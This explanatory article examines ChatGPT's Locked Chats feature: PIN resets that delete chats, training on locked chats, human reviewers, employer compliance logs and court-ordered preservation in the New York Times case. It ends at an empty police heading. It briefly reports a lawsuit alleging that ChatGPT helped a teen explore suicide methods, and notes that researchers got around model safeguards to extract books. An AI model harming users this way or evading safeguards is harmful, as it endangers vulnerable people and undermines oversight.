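OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued the company over his suicide. Axios reported that they accused ChatGPT of helping their son explore ways to kill himself. In *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In*, Hill (2025) reported for The New York Times that the boy's father found the conversations when he searched his son's phone for an explanation after the death. If the boy had locked them, his father might not have been able to read them there.

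In *introducing parental controls*, OpenAI called the controls an important step in giving parents control over their teenager's experience with ChatGPT. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that OpenAI consulted, called them "a good starting point". In a statement published in BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT*, Torney added that they work best alongside conversations about responsible use, clear family rules and active involvement by parents. Torney was speaking a year before Locked Chats launched and did not argue that parents should read their children's chats. Still, a parent who believes in active involvement could reasonably object to a feature that makes it harder to see what a child is doing.

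OpenAI said in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that it puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. It acknowledges in its parental guide that no detection system is perfect, so a parent might notice a warning sign that OpenAI's systems missed.

#### The case for a teenager's privacy

The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child set out the opposing concern in *General comment No. 25* (2021), its guidance on children's rights in the digital world. The committee describes privacy as vital to children's agency, dignity and safety. It accepts that parents may monitor a child's digital activity, but says the monitoring should be proportionate and reflect the child's growing maturity. It also warns that careless monitoring may keep a child from contacting a helpline or looking up sensitive information.

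This argument is strongest when the parent is a threat to the teenager. A teenager might ask ChatGPT how to report a violent father, or whether it's safe to come out to a family that is hostile to gay people. If a parent reads that conversation, the teenager could be in more danger.

Much of the disagreement depends on what teenagers do when they expect their parents to look. If they keep confiding in ChatGPT, a parent who checks the phone may discover a crisis in time. If they stop asking for help, or ask somewhere less safe, they lose a source of support and the parent finds nothing on the phone. Neither OpenAI nor Common Sense Media offered evidence on this when the controls launched.

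Locked Chats may change less than parents or teenagers expect, because a teenager could already hide a conversation by deleting it. A locked conversation still exists, so the teenager can choose to open it later with a parent or a counsellor. A parent who notices the Locked chats project can also ask about it, which may be a better start than trying to guess the PIN.

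## When the PIN is forgotten

Someone who forgets their account PIN can set a new one with a PIN reset, but the reset permanently deletes every locked chat in the account. If they still know the PIN, they can change it without losing anything.

### Changing and resetting a PIN

To change a PIN, the owner goes to Settings > Security and login > Account PIN, selects "Change" or "Change PIN", and enters the current code and then a new one, according to The News International. Tronco confirms that changing the PIN doesn't delete anything.

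A reset is for people who can't enter the current code. OpenAI warns that it permanently deletes:

- all locked chats
- anything ChatGPT remembered that it stored only within locked chats
- files and other content that only the old PIN protected

OpenAI Support can't recover any of this. Tronco reports that workspace administrators can't reset a member's PIN or unlock the member's chats either, so an employee who forgets the PIN can't turn to the IT department as they might with a work password.

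A reset also affects later conversations, because ChatGPT loses the information it remembered only from locked chats. For example, if the owner mentioned a bad reaction to a certain antidepressant only in those chats, ChatGPT won't have that information after the reset unless the owner mentions it again.

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat leaves any separately saved file in Library or Space. A reset should go further and also delete the uploaded files that the lock was hiding. But a bank statement that was already in Library before the owner added it to the chat should remain there.

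Someone who uses the same OpenAI account for a personal workspace and an employer's workspace has one PIN for both, and resetting it would presumably delete the locked chats in both.

OpenAI's list doesn't include regular chats or details that ChatGPT remembered before the owner locked a conversation. Someone who resets the PIN to get rid of a secret should therefore check regular Memory too.

### What to try before a reset

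Someone who forgets the PIN doesn't have to reset it straight away. OpenAI keeps saved chats, locked or not, until the user deletes them or a workspace's retention policy removes them, so the owner of a personal account can leave the locked chats alone for months in case they remember the PIN. Until then, they may be unable to lock any more chats, because locking a chat also requires the PIN, according to The News International's instructions.

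An owner whose phone still opens locked chats with a face or fingerprint can copy anything important before resetting the PIN. They may also be able to keep whole conversations by permanently unlocking them, but ChatGPT could then use those conversations to personalise regular chats.

It's less clear whether device unlock can make a reset unnecessary. OpenAI doesn't mention in its overview that device unlock lets someone choose a new PIN, and The News International's instructions for changing a PIN require the old one. For anyone relying on device unlock, it's safer to copy their chats before replacing the phone or signing out of ChatGPT, since the app might ask for the PIN when they set it up again.

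The owner can also try a data export, which OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* recommends for checking which conversations an account still contains. The export may not include locked chats, so the owner should look for them in it before resetting anything. If an export did include locked chats without requiring the PIN, a snooper could use it to read them too.

### Why a reset deletes the chats

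OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the deletion in its overview, but it is probably meant to stop someone else from using a reset to read the chats. Suppose a brother borrows an unlocked phone and finds the Locked chats project. If a reset kept the conversations, he could claim to have forgotten the PIN, choose a new one and read everything. Because a reset deletes them, he would find an empty project.

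OpenAI could ask for proof of identity and then keep the chats, but the brother has most of the usual proof. A code sent by email or text message would probably arrive on the phone he's holding, which may also have the ChatGPT password saved. Asking a support agent to decide wouldn't be much safer, since a close relative can answer many questions about the owner's life.

OpenAI used a similar argument in April to explain why Advanced Account Security turns off recovery by email and text message. An attacker who has taken over someone's email account or phone number could use it to get into their ChatGPT account.

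This is a good reason for the rule, but deletion isn't technically necessary. Locked chats aren't end-to-end encrypted, so OpenAI could connect the old chats to a new PIN, but it chose to delete them instead.

#### A possible compromise

OpenAI could keep the chats for 30 days after a reset and restore them for anyone who enters the old PIN. The brother couldn't restore them because he doesn't know it. But an owner who found the old PIN a week later could, and so could an owner whose brother had reset the PIN out of spite.

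Letting the old PIN restore chats after a reset would put some people at risk. Someone who resets the PIN to stop an abusive partner from reading the chats needs them deleted immediately, because the partner could force them to reveal the old PIN and then restore everything. OpenAI could let the owner choose between a reset that deletes the chats and one that keeps them, though the partner might insist on the second.

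### Losing chats by accident

People are likely to lock conversations they want to keep, since they could delete the others or use Temporary Chat. If someone tracking an illness in a locked chat forgot the PIN and reset it, they could lose the whole record just when a doctor asked about it.

Device unlock makes people more likely to forget the PIN. Someone who always opens locked chats with their face may type the PIN once, when they set it up, and not need it again until they try to read a locked chat on a laptop. By then they may have forgotten it.

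### When another person resets the PIN

OpenAI doesn't specify in its overview what identity check a PIN reset requires, and neither do Tronco, McNeal or The News International. ChatGPT may ask for the account password or a new sign-in. If it doesn't, anyone who picks up a device with the account open could use a reset to delete all the locked chats, even without being able to read them.

That would be a smaller change than it seems, because anyone using an open account can already delete its regular chats. The "Delete all chats" option under Settings > Data controls also deletes conversations inside projects, but OpenAI doesn't explain in that guide whether it deletes locked chats.

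Some people expect a lock to prevent deletion. In *Please Add a Chat Lock to Protect Important Conversations*, J.E., who gave their age as ten, described sharing an account with family members who sometimes deleted or changed chats by accident. J.E. wanted a lock that would stop anyone from deleting or editing a chat without unlocking it first. Locked Chats should prevent many of these accidents because locked conversations don't appear in the regular history. But it can't guarantee that a conversation will survive if a relative can reset the PIN.

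The danger is greater when the other person is angry. A partner who finds a project they can't open might reset the PIN in revenge, or because they suspect it contains evidence against them. Someone who uses a locked chat to record abuse should also keep a copy somewhere the partner can't reach, such as with a trusted friend or lawyer.

The owner might be able to find out what happened by checking security history, although OpenAI doesn't say in its release notes whether that history includes PIN resets. Even if it does, the entry might show only that someone reset the PIN on the owner's own phone, and the chats would still be gone.

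### What "permanently deletes" means

When a user deletes an ordinary chat, it disappears from their account immediately, but OpenAI can take up to 30 days to delete it from its systems. OpenAI doesn't mention PIN resets in its retention guide. If the same timetable applies to them, the owner loses the locked chats at once, while OpenAI may still have copies for up to 30 days.

OpenAI makes two exceptions to the 30-day limit. It may keep a chat that it has already "de-identified" and separated from the user's account, removing the information that connects the chat to that person. It may also keep a chat longer to meet security or legal obligations, such as a court order.

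These copies don't help someone who regrets a reset. OpenAI states that users can't restore a deleted chat themselves or through Support, even during the 30 days. "Permanently" therefore means that the owner can't get the chats back, though copies may remain for a time after the reset.

An employee who has lost an important conversation could ask whether the organisation's message logs contain a copy, but this would mean telling the employer about the conversation.

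### Advanced Account Security

Users of Advanced Account Security also accept a risk of permanent loss in return for stronger protection. OpenAI designed this optional setting for people at greater risk of digital attacks, such as journalists, politicians and dissidents, but anyone with an eligible personal account can use it. Since 1 June, OpenAI has required it for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved security professionals access to the company's most capable and permissive cybersecurity models.

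The setting turns off passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. Users instead sign in with a passkey (a credential stored on a device or in a password manager) or a security key (a small physical device). According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, they need at least two such methods, including one that works across devices.

During enrolment, users must also save a set of recovery keys and confirm that they have done so. Someone who loses their passkeys and security keys can enter a recovery key, wait 48 hours and then finish recovering the account. Each recovery key works only once. Users who think somebody else has their recovery keys can replace the whole set in their account, which cancels the old ones.

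A user who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account. OpenAI Support can explain the remaining options, but it can't reset the password, turn off Advanced Account Security or add a new way to sign in. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about ChatGPT’s new Advanced Account Security features* quotes OpenAI as saying that the setting "prioritizes security over convenience".

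Locked Chats involves a similar trade-off, but with less preparation. Users who enrol in Advanced Account Security have at least two ways to sign in and a set of recovery keys before the stricter rules begin. Locking a chat requires only a four-digit PIN, and OpenAI's overview doesn't mention a recovery key for it. A user locked out of their account might also get back in if they later find a recovery key, but finding the old PIN after a reset doesn't help.

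Losing an account protected by Advanced Account Security means losing access to everything in it. A PIN reset deletes only locked chats and the material kept with them, so a simpler system is easier to justify. But a recovery key would be a reasonable option for people who lock conversations they need to keep.

Turning on Advanced Account Security doesn't solve a forgotten PIN. It could make things worse for someone who relies on device unlock, because enrolling signs them out on every device. They should copy their locked chats before enrolling.

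### A professor who lost two years of chats

Marcel Bucher, a professor of plant sciences at the University of Cologne, lost two years of work in ChatGPT after changing a setting in August 2025. He described the loss in a column for Nature in January 2026. According to Slashdot's *When Two Years of Academic Work Vanished With a Single Click*, he had switched off a "data consent" option to see whether ChatGPT's features would still work. ChatGPT then deleted all his chats and emptied his project folders.

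The lost material included grant applications, lecture plans and analyses of exams. IFLScience quotes Bucher as writing that there was no warning and no way to undo the deletion. Windows Central's *ChatGPT erased two years of a professor’s work with one click* notes that he had saved copies of some conversations, but much of the work was gone.

When Bucher contacted OpenAI, the company told him that it couldn't recover the chats and referred to "privacy by design". In *Privacy by design means what it says on the tin*, Belshaw quotes Bucher's reply that a paying subscriber should be able to expect a warning before irreversible deletion, a temporary recovery option, and backups.

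A PIN reset meets the first of these expectations better than the setting Bucher changed, because OpenAI warns about the deletion on its help page, though it offers no way to recover the chats. Bucher still had full access to his work when he changed the setting, so he had no reason to expect a loss. Someone resetting a forgotten PIN may already be unable to open the chats, and loses the chance to get back in by remembering the code.

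Other academics and writers thought Bucher should have kept better copies. Krammer (2026), in *Your bot of choice is not a filing cabinet*, accepted that Bucher deserved sympathy but thought the more important lesson was about how researchers manage their data. Belshaw called it "cavalier" to have no backups of work that one's living depends on.

Belshaw had recently lost data too, after setting up a "duress" password on a phone and entering it by accident. The password wipes the phone, so that someone forced to unlock it can destroy its contents instead. Belshaw lost everything on the phone but was glad that the password had worked as promised.

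That reasoning is less convincing for Locked Chats. Belshaw had chosen a tool meant to destroy data, while most people who lock a chat want to hide it and keep it. They may not think about deletion until they have forgotten the PIN. But Belshaw's advice about backups still applies. A copy in an encrypted notes app or a password manager would survive a reset without letting anyone who borrows the phone read the conversation.

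## Whether locked chats are used to train models

Locking a chat doesn't stop OpenAI from using it to train models. A separate setting, "Improve the model for everyone", controls training, and OpenAI says locking a chat doesn't change that setting. If the setting is on, OpenAI may train on locked chats as well as regular ones.

The table shows the four combinations for a new conversation on a personal account.

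| | Setting on | Setting off |
|---|---|---|
| Regular chat | OpenAI may train on it | OpenAI doesn't train on it, with a few exceptions |
| Locked chat | OpenAI may train on it | OpenAI doesn't train on it, with the same exceptions |

To keep a saved chat out of training, a user has to change the training setting, whether or not the chat is locked. Archiving the chat makes no difference, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also excludes Temporary Chats from training as long as they stay temporary.

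### The default on each plan

On the Free, Plus and Pro plans, the setting is on until the user turns it off. OpenAI's guide to the setting doesn't name the Go plan, but *ChatGPT Data Privacy*, a guide by the consultancy DataNorth, lists Go among the plans where training is on by default. It is safer for Go subscribers to assume the setting is on for them too.

OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts unless the organisation opts in, according to its article *How your data is used to improve model performance*. So someone who locks a chat on a work account may be giving OpenAI less training data than someone who locks one on a personal account and never changes the settings.

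OpenAI's guides conflict on the model-training setting for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says it is off by default, but *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists it as on. A parent can check it by selecting the teenager's name in Settings > Parental controls. The teenager can see the setting but can't change it while the accounts are linked.

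### Turning the setting off

On the web, the user opens the account menu, goes to Settings > Data controls, turns off "Improve the model for everyone" and selects "Done". On a phone, the same settings are under the profile icon in the sidebar. The change applies to the account on the web and on phones. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in has to turn the setting off in each browser, because ChatGPT saves the choice there.

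This doesn't delete or hide any chats, and it doesn't turn off Memory.

Voice has a separate training control. People who talk to ChatGPT in locked chats may want to check it too, since the main switch may not cover everything they share by voice. Kaspersky's *Privacy settings in ChatGPT* describes another option, off by default, for video from the phone's camera during voice chats.

Even with the main setting off, OpenAI may train on some conversations. People are most likely to allow this by accident when they give feedback. If a user selects thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. OpenAI doesn't exempt locked chats from this rule in either of its guides to training. Someone who gives a thumbs up to a kind answer about a miscarriage could therefore allow OpenAI to train on everything else in the chat.

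A second exception affects far fewer people. OpenAI runs Trusted Access programmes for sensitive work, including one called Daybreak Blue. During Daybreak sessions on a personal account, OpenAI may use what the person writes to improve its models, regardless of their model-training setting. OpenAI says this helps it guard against cyber misuse.

### Chats from before the change

OpenAI promises not to train on *new* conversations after a user opts out (the emphasis is OpenAI's, in *What if I want to keep my history on*). It makes no such promise about earlier conversations, even if the user later locks them.

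Suppose that in November a nurse on the Plus plan starts a chat about their drinking, with the training setting on, and locks it the same evening. In January they turn the setting off. OpenAI may already have trained on the November messages, or may still do so. It may also train on messages the nurse adds to the same chat in February, because OpenAI doesn't explain whether "new conversations" includes new messages in an old one. The nurse would be safer starting a new chat and locking that.

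Deleting the November chat would probably prevent some later uses of it, but wouldn't change a model OpenAI had already trained on it.

### What OpenAI removes before training

OpenAI says it *may* use people's conversations to train models, but its guides don't explain how it selects them or what share it uses. It says it first takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* describes this as working to remove personal identifiers "wherever possible".

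One of its tools is Privacy Filter, a small AI model that finds personal details in text and replaces them with labels. OpenAI has released a version that anyone can use, and its own systems run a version with extra training. The released model looks for eight kinds of information:

- names of private individuals
- addresses
- email addresses
- phone numbers
- web addresses
- dates
- account numbers
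- secrets such as passwords

On a standard test, the released model found 98% of the personal details. At that rate, it would miss one detail on average in a conversation with 50. OpenAI's announcement didn't include a score for real ChatGPT conversations, and the model can do much worse on unfamiliar material. In one specialised area, its combined accuracy score was 54% before OpenAI trained it on some examples and 96% afterwards.

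A person can also be recognisable without any of these details. Someone might write, "I'm the only midwife on the island, and my husband runs the ferry." That sentence contains no name, address or number, so the filter could leave it unchanged, though any islander would know who wrote it. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter isn't an anonymisation tool and can miss uncommon identifiers.

### People who read the chats

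People also read some conversations. Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the answers. Their work helps OpenAI train ChatGPT, for example to flatter people less and to stop presenting itself as human.

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before they read anything. But it acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contractors can also see a summary of the user's memories above the conversation. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live, which would make the midwife easier to identify.

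Both reports came out five weeks before Locked Chats. OpenAI doesn't say in its overview of the feature whether contractors can read locked chats, or whether the summary can include things ChatGPT remembers only from those chats. It's safest to assume that a contractor could read a locked chat while the model-improvement setting is on.

Turning the setting off should keep new chats out of this kind of review, because its purpose is to improve the models. People at OpenAI may still read a chat for other reasons, such as safety.

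### Why a model can't forget one chat

A user can delete a saved memory, but a conversation that OpenAI has used for training is much harder to remove.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that a language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next word in a text, and the training process adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. One chat may change many parameters by tiny amounts, and an enormous number of other texts change the same parameters, so nobody can simply find the nurse's chat in the model and delete it.

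Kaspersky tells users that their text cannot be removed from a model that has already been trained on it. OpenAI could train a new model without the chat, but doing this every time someone asked would be far too expensive.

People can still ask OpenAI to remove verifiable personal data from ChatGPT's answers, according to OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence*. This could help someone whose home address keeps appearing, but blocking an answer doesn't by itself undo the training behind it.

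### Could ChatGPT repeat a private chat?

Models memorise some of the texts they are trained on, and researchers have made them reproduce long passages almost word for word. OpenAI, however, says its models don't keep copies of their training data, and compares them to a teacher who can explain ideas without having memorised the original materials.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 and measured how much of the first Harry Potter book each reproduced in its most successful run.

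| Model | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% |

These were the most striking results. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of the text or less. They also had to get around safeguards in the Claude and OpenAI models. ChatGPT now uses newer models, and we can't infer from the 4% figure how much text they would reproduce.

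A famous novel is also much easier to extract than a private chat. Copies and quotations of it appear all over the internet, and the researchers could give the model its opening words. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that memorisation depends on the model's size, how often a text appears in the training data, and how much of it someone supplies. The nurse's chat might appear only once, and a stranger wouldn't know how it begins. OpenAI also removes duplicates from its training data to make repetition less likely.

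That doesn't eliminate the risk. According to the same summary, researchers recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that larger models can be more vulnerable.

*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) gives more direct evidence about conversations. Task bots are chatbots that do a particular job, such as making bookings, and keep a record of what the customer wants. The researchers tried to recover these records from the bots. When they started with no part of a record, up to 67% of the individual details they extracted, such as names, were correct, as were up to 26% of the complete records. When they had part of a record, all the individual details they extracted were correct in the best case.

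These percentages are the share of the researchers' extractions that were correct, not the share of the training data they recovered, which could be small.

The study also found a reason why conversations may be easier to memorise than other text that appears only once. The training data repeated earlier parts of a conversation with each new turn, so the bots were trained on the same words many times. OpenAI doesn't say whether it prepares ChatGPT conversations similarly. But the researchers also found that memorisation was less likely because many different replies can fit the same message.

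None of these experiments recovered a ChatGPT user's private conversation. A contractor reading a locked chat is probably a more realistic concern than a stranger getting ChatGPT to recite it.

### Does the padlock mislead people?

Several journalists have criticised Locked Chats for sounding more private than it is. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new Locked Chats feature sounds great for privacy until you read the fine print* objects that the PIN keeps out curious people but doesn't change what happens to the user's data. Tronco made the same distinction in Fortune and pointed out that users have to review their data controls separately.

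The criticism depends on what people assume when they see a lock. None of the studies below tested Locked Chats, but they give some idea of how people think about chatbots and privacy settings.

*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. The researchers had examined 87 chatbot apps and identified nine common privacy and security controls, including an opt-out from training. Each participant considered four of these controls and rated how much each would affect their willingness to use a chatbot, how protected they would feel, and how helpful they thought the chatbot would be.

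Options to delete conversations or data had the largest positive effect, larger than that of the training opt-out, which participants found hard to understand. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more questions about what the controls did, so their results may understate how confused ordinary users are.

This supports the critics' concern, since people who don't understand the training setting are unlikely to realise that locking a chat leaves it on. But many participants also doubted that privacy controls would work as promised, and people that sceptical may not expect much from a lock.

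Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research on a "control paradox", in which people who have more control over their information take greater risks with it. If the sense of control from a PIN has the same effect, people may confide more in ChatGPT, and OpenAI could then train on more sensitive conversations.

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, but many of them had still discussed their health, money or legal problems with ChatGPT.

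There is less evidence about how many people turn training off. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study of students, reports that only two mentioned opting out when asked beforehand how they protected their information. Others may have opted out without mentioning it.

#### OpenAI's side

OpenAI discloses this limit near the top of the help page and again in the launch notes. Anyone who doesn't want their chats used for training can turn that off with a separate switch.

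It makes sense to keep locking a chat separate from the choice about training. Someone might want to hide a chat from a spouse but be happy for OpenAI to learn from it. Another person might want to keep every conversation out of training without having to enter a PIN to read them.

People lock chats from a menu in the app, and many will never open the help page. The best place to mention training and link to the setting would be the message that asks them to confirm the lock. OpenAI's overview doesn't give the wording of that message, which may already do this.

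OpenAI could exclude locked chats from training automatically, as ITPro reports it does for everyone who turns on Advanced Account Security. Many people probably expect this from a lock, but OpenAI would lose some of the conversations it uses to improve ChatGPT.

404 Media raised a similar question about the contractors, asking OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. Constantin reports that OpenAI didn't answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. Citing a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, Constantin argues that European law required OpenAI to inform users when it collected their conversations. That ruling concerned data that one organisation passes to another, so it doesn't settle what OpenAI should tell someone who locks a chat.

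### What other AI companies do

Training on users' chats is common in the industry. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the privacy policies of leading AI developers and found that OpenAI and Microsoft said they might train on users' data but offered ways to opt out. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would move to a similar opt-out system.

Google and Meta also said they could use people's chatbot conversations, but the researchers found no clear way to opt out in either company's policies. Microsoft and Meta might combine chats with information from their other products.

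Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use human reviewers. Anthropic told 404 Media that people review chats from users who have turned on the relevant setting, after the company removes account identifiers. Google tells Gemini users that people review some of their saved chats.

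## What employers, courts and police can still obtain

An employer, a court or the police may be able to get a locked chat without the PIN, because OpenAI can supply a copy from its servers.

### Locked chats on a work or university account

Suppose an accountant uses a managed ChatGPT account, which their employer controls, to draft a complaint about their manager and then locks the chat. A colleague who borrows the accountant's laptop can't open the chat. But if the employer has ChatGPT Enterprise, authorised staff can read the messages in the logs that OpenAI supplies through its Compliance Platform.

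OpenAI says that an account PIN "does not prevent authorized access through the Compliance Platform". The platform's logs are a separate record, so a company can read them without the PIN and without opening an employee's ChatGPT.

To get the messages, the organisation needs an Admin key, a credential that lets software collect data from the workspace. Only a workspace owner can give a key permission to read conversations, though other administrators can grant access to some other records, such as sign-ins. The software then downloads the logs to the organisation's own systems, where staff can search them. Organisations use this kind of software to gather evidence for lawsuits and internal investigations, catch leaks of confidential information and look for security threats.

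The accountant's manager therefore can't read the complaint just by being a manager, or even an administrator. They would need a workspace owner's approval, though in a small organisation the manager may be the owner. OpenAI records each request to the platform, but its guide doesn't mention telling members when someone has read their messages.

OpenAI keeps the logs for 30 days. An organisation that wants them for longer has to download them regularly, and can store its copies for as long as its policies allow. If the employer downloads the accountant's messages on Tuesday, deleting the chat on Wednesday won't remove that copy. But an employer that has never downloaded the logs can't use them in June to read a message from March.

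An employer may be able to see more than messages. OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, which introduced an earlier version of the service, listed uploaded files and ChatGPT's memories among the records OpenAI supplied. The company's current guide mentions only messages when it discusses locked chats, so it's unclear whether an employer can also see what ChatGPT remembers from those chats.

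#### Business and personal accounts

The Business plan doesn't include the Compliance Platform, but an administrator may still be able to see, export, keep or delete employees' conversations, depending on the organisation's settings and the law. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* gives this warning for Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts.

OpenAI doesn't mention locked chats in that notice. Administrators can't unlock a member's chats on Business or Enterprise accounts. Enterprise messages still reach the logs, though, so the rule doesn't guarantee privacy on a Business account.

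A personal account normally has no administrator. If the accountant had written the complaint in one, the employer couldn't have used the Compliance Platform to read it, even if the accountant was signed in to both the personal and work accounts on the same phone. The employer might still have seen the conversation if it had installed monitoring software on the accountant's work computer.

People who registered a personal account with a work email address have less protection. An organisation can verify that it owns the address's domain (the part after the @ sign), and its administrators may then gain access to the account's data.

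Since 23 October, OpenAI has given people who must move out of a personal workspace for this reason seven days to prepare. They can export their conversations in that time, but they can't enter the employer's Enterprise or Edu workspace until they migrate or deactivate the personal one. OpenAI doesn't explain in its release notes what happens to locked chats during a migration. Before migrating, it would be sensible to copy anything important and delete anything the employer shouldn't see.

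### The New York Times case

A court can also require OpenAI to keep or hand over conversations, even those of users who aren't involved in the lawsuit. The best-known example began as a copyright dispute.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission to build AI products. Other publishers and authors brought similar claims. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a dozen of the cases went to a single court in Manhattan in April 2025.

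The publishers wanted to find out how ChatGPT had used their articles in its answers. Some of the evidence was in users' conversations, and OpenAI was routinely deleting some of them.

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. In January 2025 she asked whether the company could set aside or anonymise chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI objected that many privacy laws gave users a right to deletion, and by May it still hadn't told her whether it would set the chats aside without a court order.

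The 13 May order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". It applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans (Team is now called Business), and many customers who used OpenAI's models in their own software. It didn't apply to Enterprise or Edu. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that it also covered temporary chats.

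For about four and a half months, OpenAI had to keep copies of chats that users had deleted and could no longer see. It stored these copies separately and said that only a small legal and security team could access them.

The two sides then agreed to end the arrangement. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) reports that the court approved their agreement on 9 October 2025, ending the general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts listed in the agreement.

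Later that October, OpenAI said it still held some user data from April to September 2025. It had not given that data to The Times.

#### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The publishers also wanted to read conversations that OpenAI had kept. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says The Times first demanded 1.4 billion of them. The dispute then narrowed to 20 million, which OpenAI selected at random from consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024.

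OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversation logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026), so the sample of twenty million contained at most about one in every thousand.

OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that might contain text from the publishers' articles. Wang instead ordered the company to produce the whole sample. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order and rejected OpenAI's argument that it would invade users' privacy, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported.

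OpenAI complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company first ran a process to remove or mask personal information. It also limited the publishers' ability to copy or print conversations that weren't directly relevant. Outside lawyers for The Times and their technical consultants could read the sample but weren't allowed to make it public.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more ChatGPT conversations. Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) describes them as anonymous and as having recently come to light. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles.

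#### Was it an invasion of privacy?

OpenAI argued that the demand exposed personal conversations from people with no connection to the lawsuit. A Times spokesperson, quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, replied that nobody's privacy was at risk because OpenAI was anonymising the chats itself and a court order protected them.

The spokesperson's assurance was too strong, because some people, such as the island's only midwife, would be recognisable even without their names. The risk is still much lower than if OpenAI published the chats, since only a limited group could read them.

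OpenAI's own analysis suggests that very few of the conversations contained copied articles. In October 2026, it told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim copies in a sample of 20 million conversations, or about one for every 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

This supports OpenAI's complaint that almost everyone in the sample was a bystander. But OpenAI now uses the low number in its defence, and nobody could have calculated it from a handful of suspicious chats. The figure also counts only verbatim copying, while the publishers' case is broader.

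The publishers don't trust OpenAI to choose which records they see. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish the company for withholding datasets and ChatGPT logs, O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. A lawyer for the Daily News accused OpenAI of making misleading statements for two years about its ability to search those records.

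The main copyright question was still open in mid-November 2026. Both sides had asked Stein to decide it without a trial, and he had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

#### Why a lock would have made no difference

Locked Chats didn't exist when OpenAI collected the 20 million conversations. If it had, a locked chat would have been as likely as any other chat to appear in a random sample of OpenAI's records, because a lock doesn't override the company's legal obligations.

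Even deleting a chat, which goes much further than locking it, didn't remove OpenAI's copy while the preservation order was in force. A similar order today would probably cover chats that users lost by resetting their PIN. End-to-end encryption could have limited what OpenAI was able to hand over in readable form.

### Divorces and other private lawsuits

In a divorce or a dispute with an employer, the other side may want one person's chats. OpenAI (2026) published instructions in April for lawyers who want a user's data for a civil case.

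To obtain a user's data from OpenAI, a lawyer in the United States needs a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) or a court order. It must come from one of two California courts or, if it comes from another state, be recognised by a California court. The lawyer should identify the account, for example by its email address, because OpenAI may not be able to find it from a name or phone number alone. OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything, when this is legal and appropriate.

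OpenAI may object if a lawyer requests chats without first trying to get them from the user, which is usually simpler anyway. If a husband has discussed hidden savings in a locked chat, a court can order him to produce the conversation. He knows the PIN, so the lock doesn't give him a reason to refuse.

Resetting the PIN to delete a locked chat could make a user's legal position worse. Courts can penalise people for destroying evidence they have a duty to keep, and OpenAI might still have a copy.

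### Police requests

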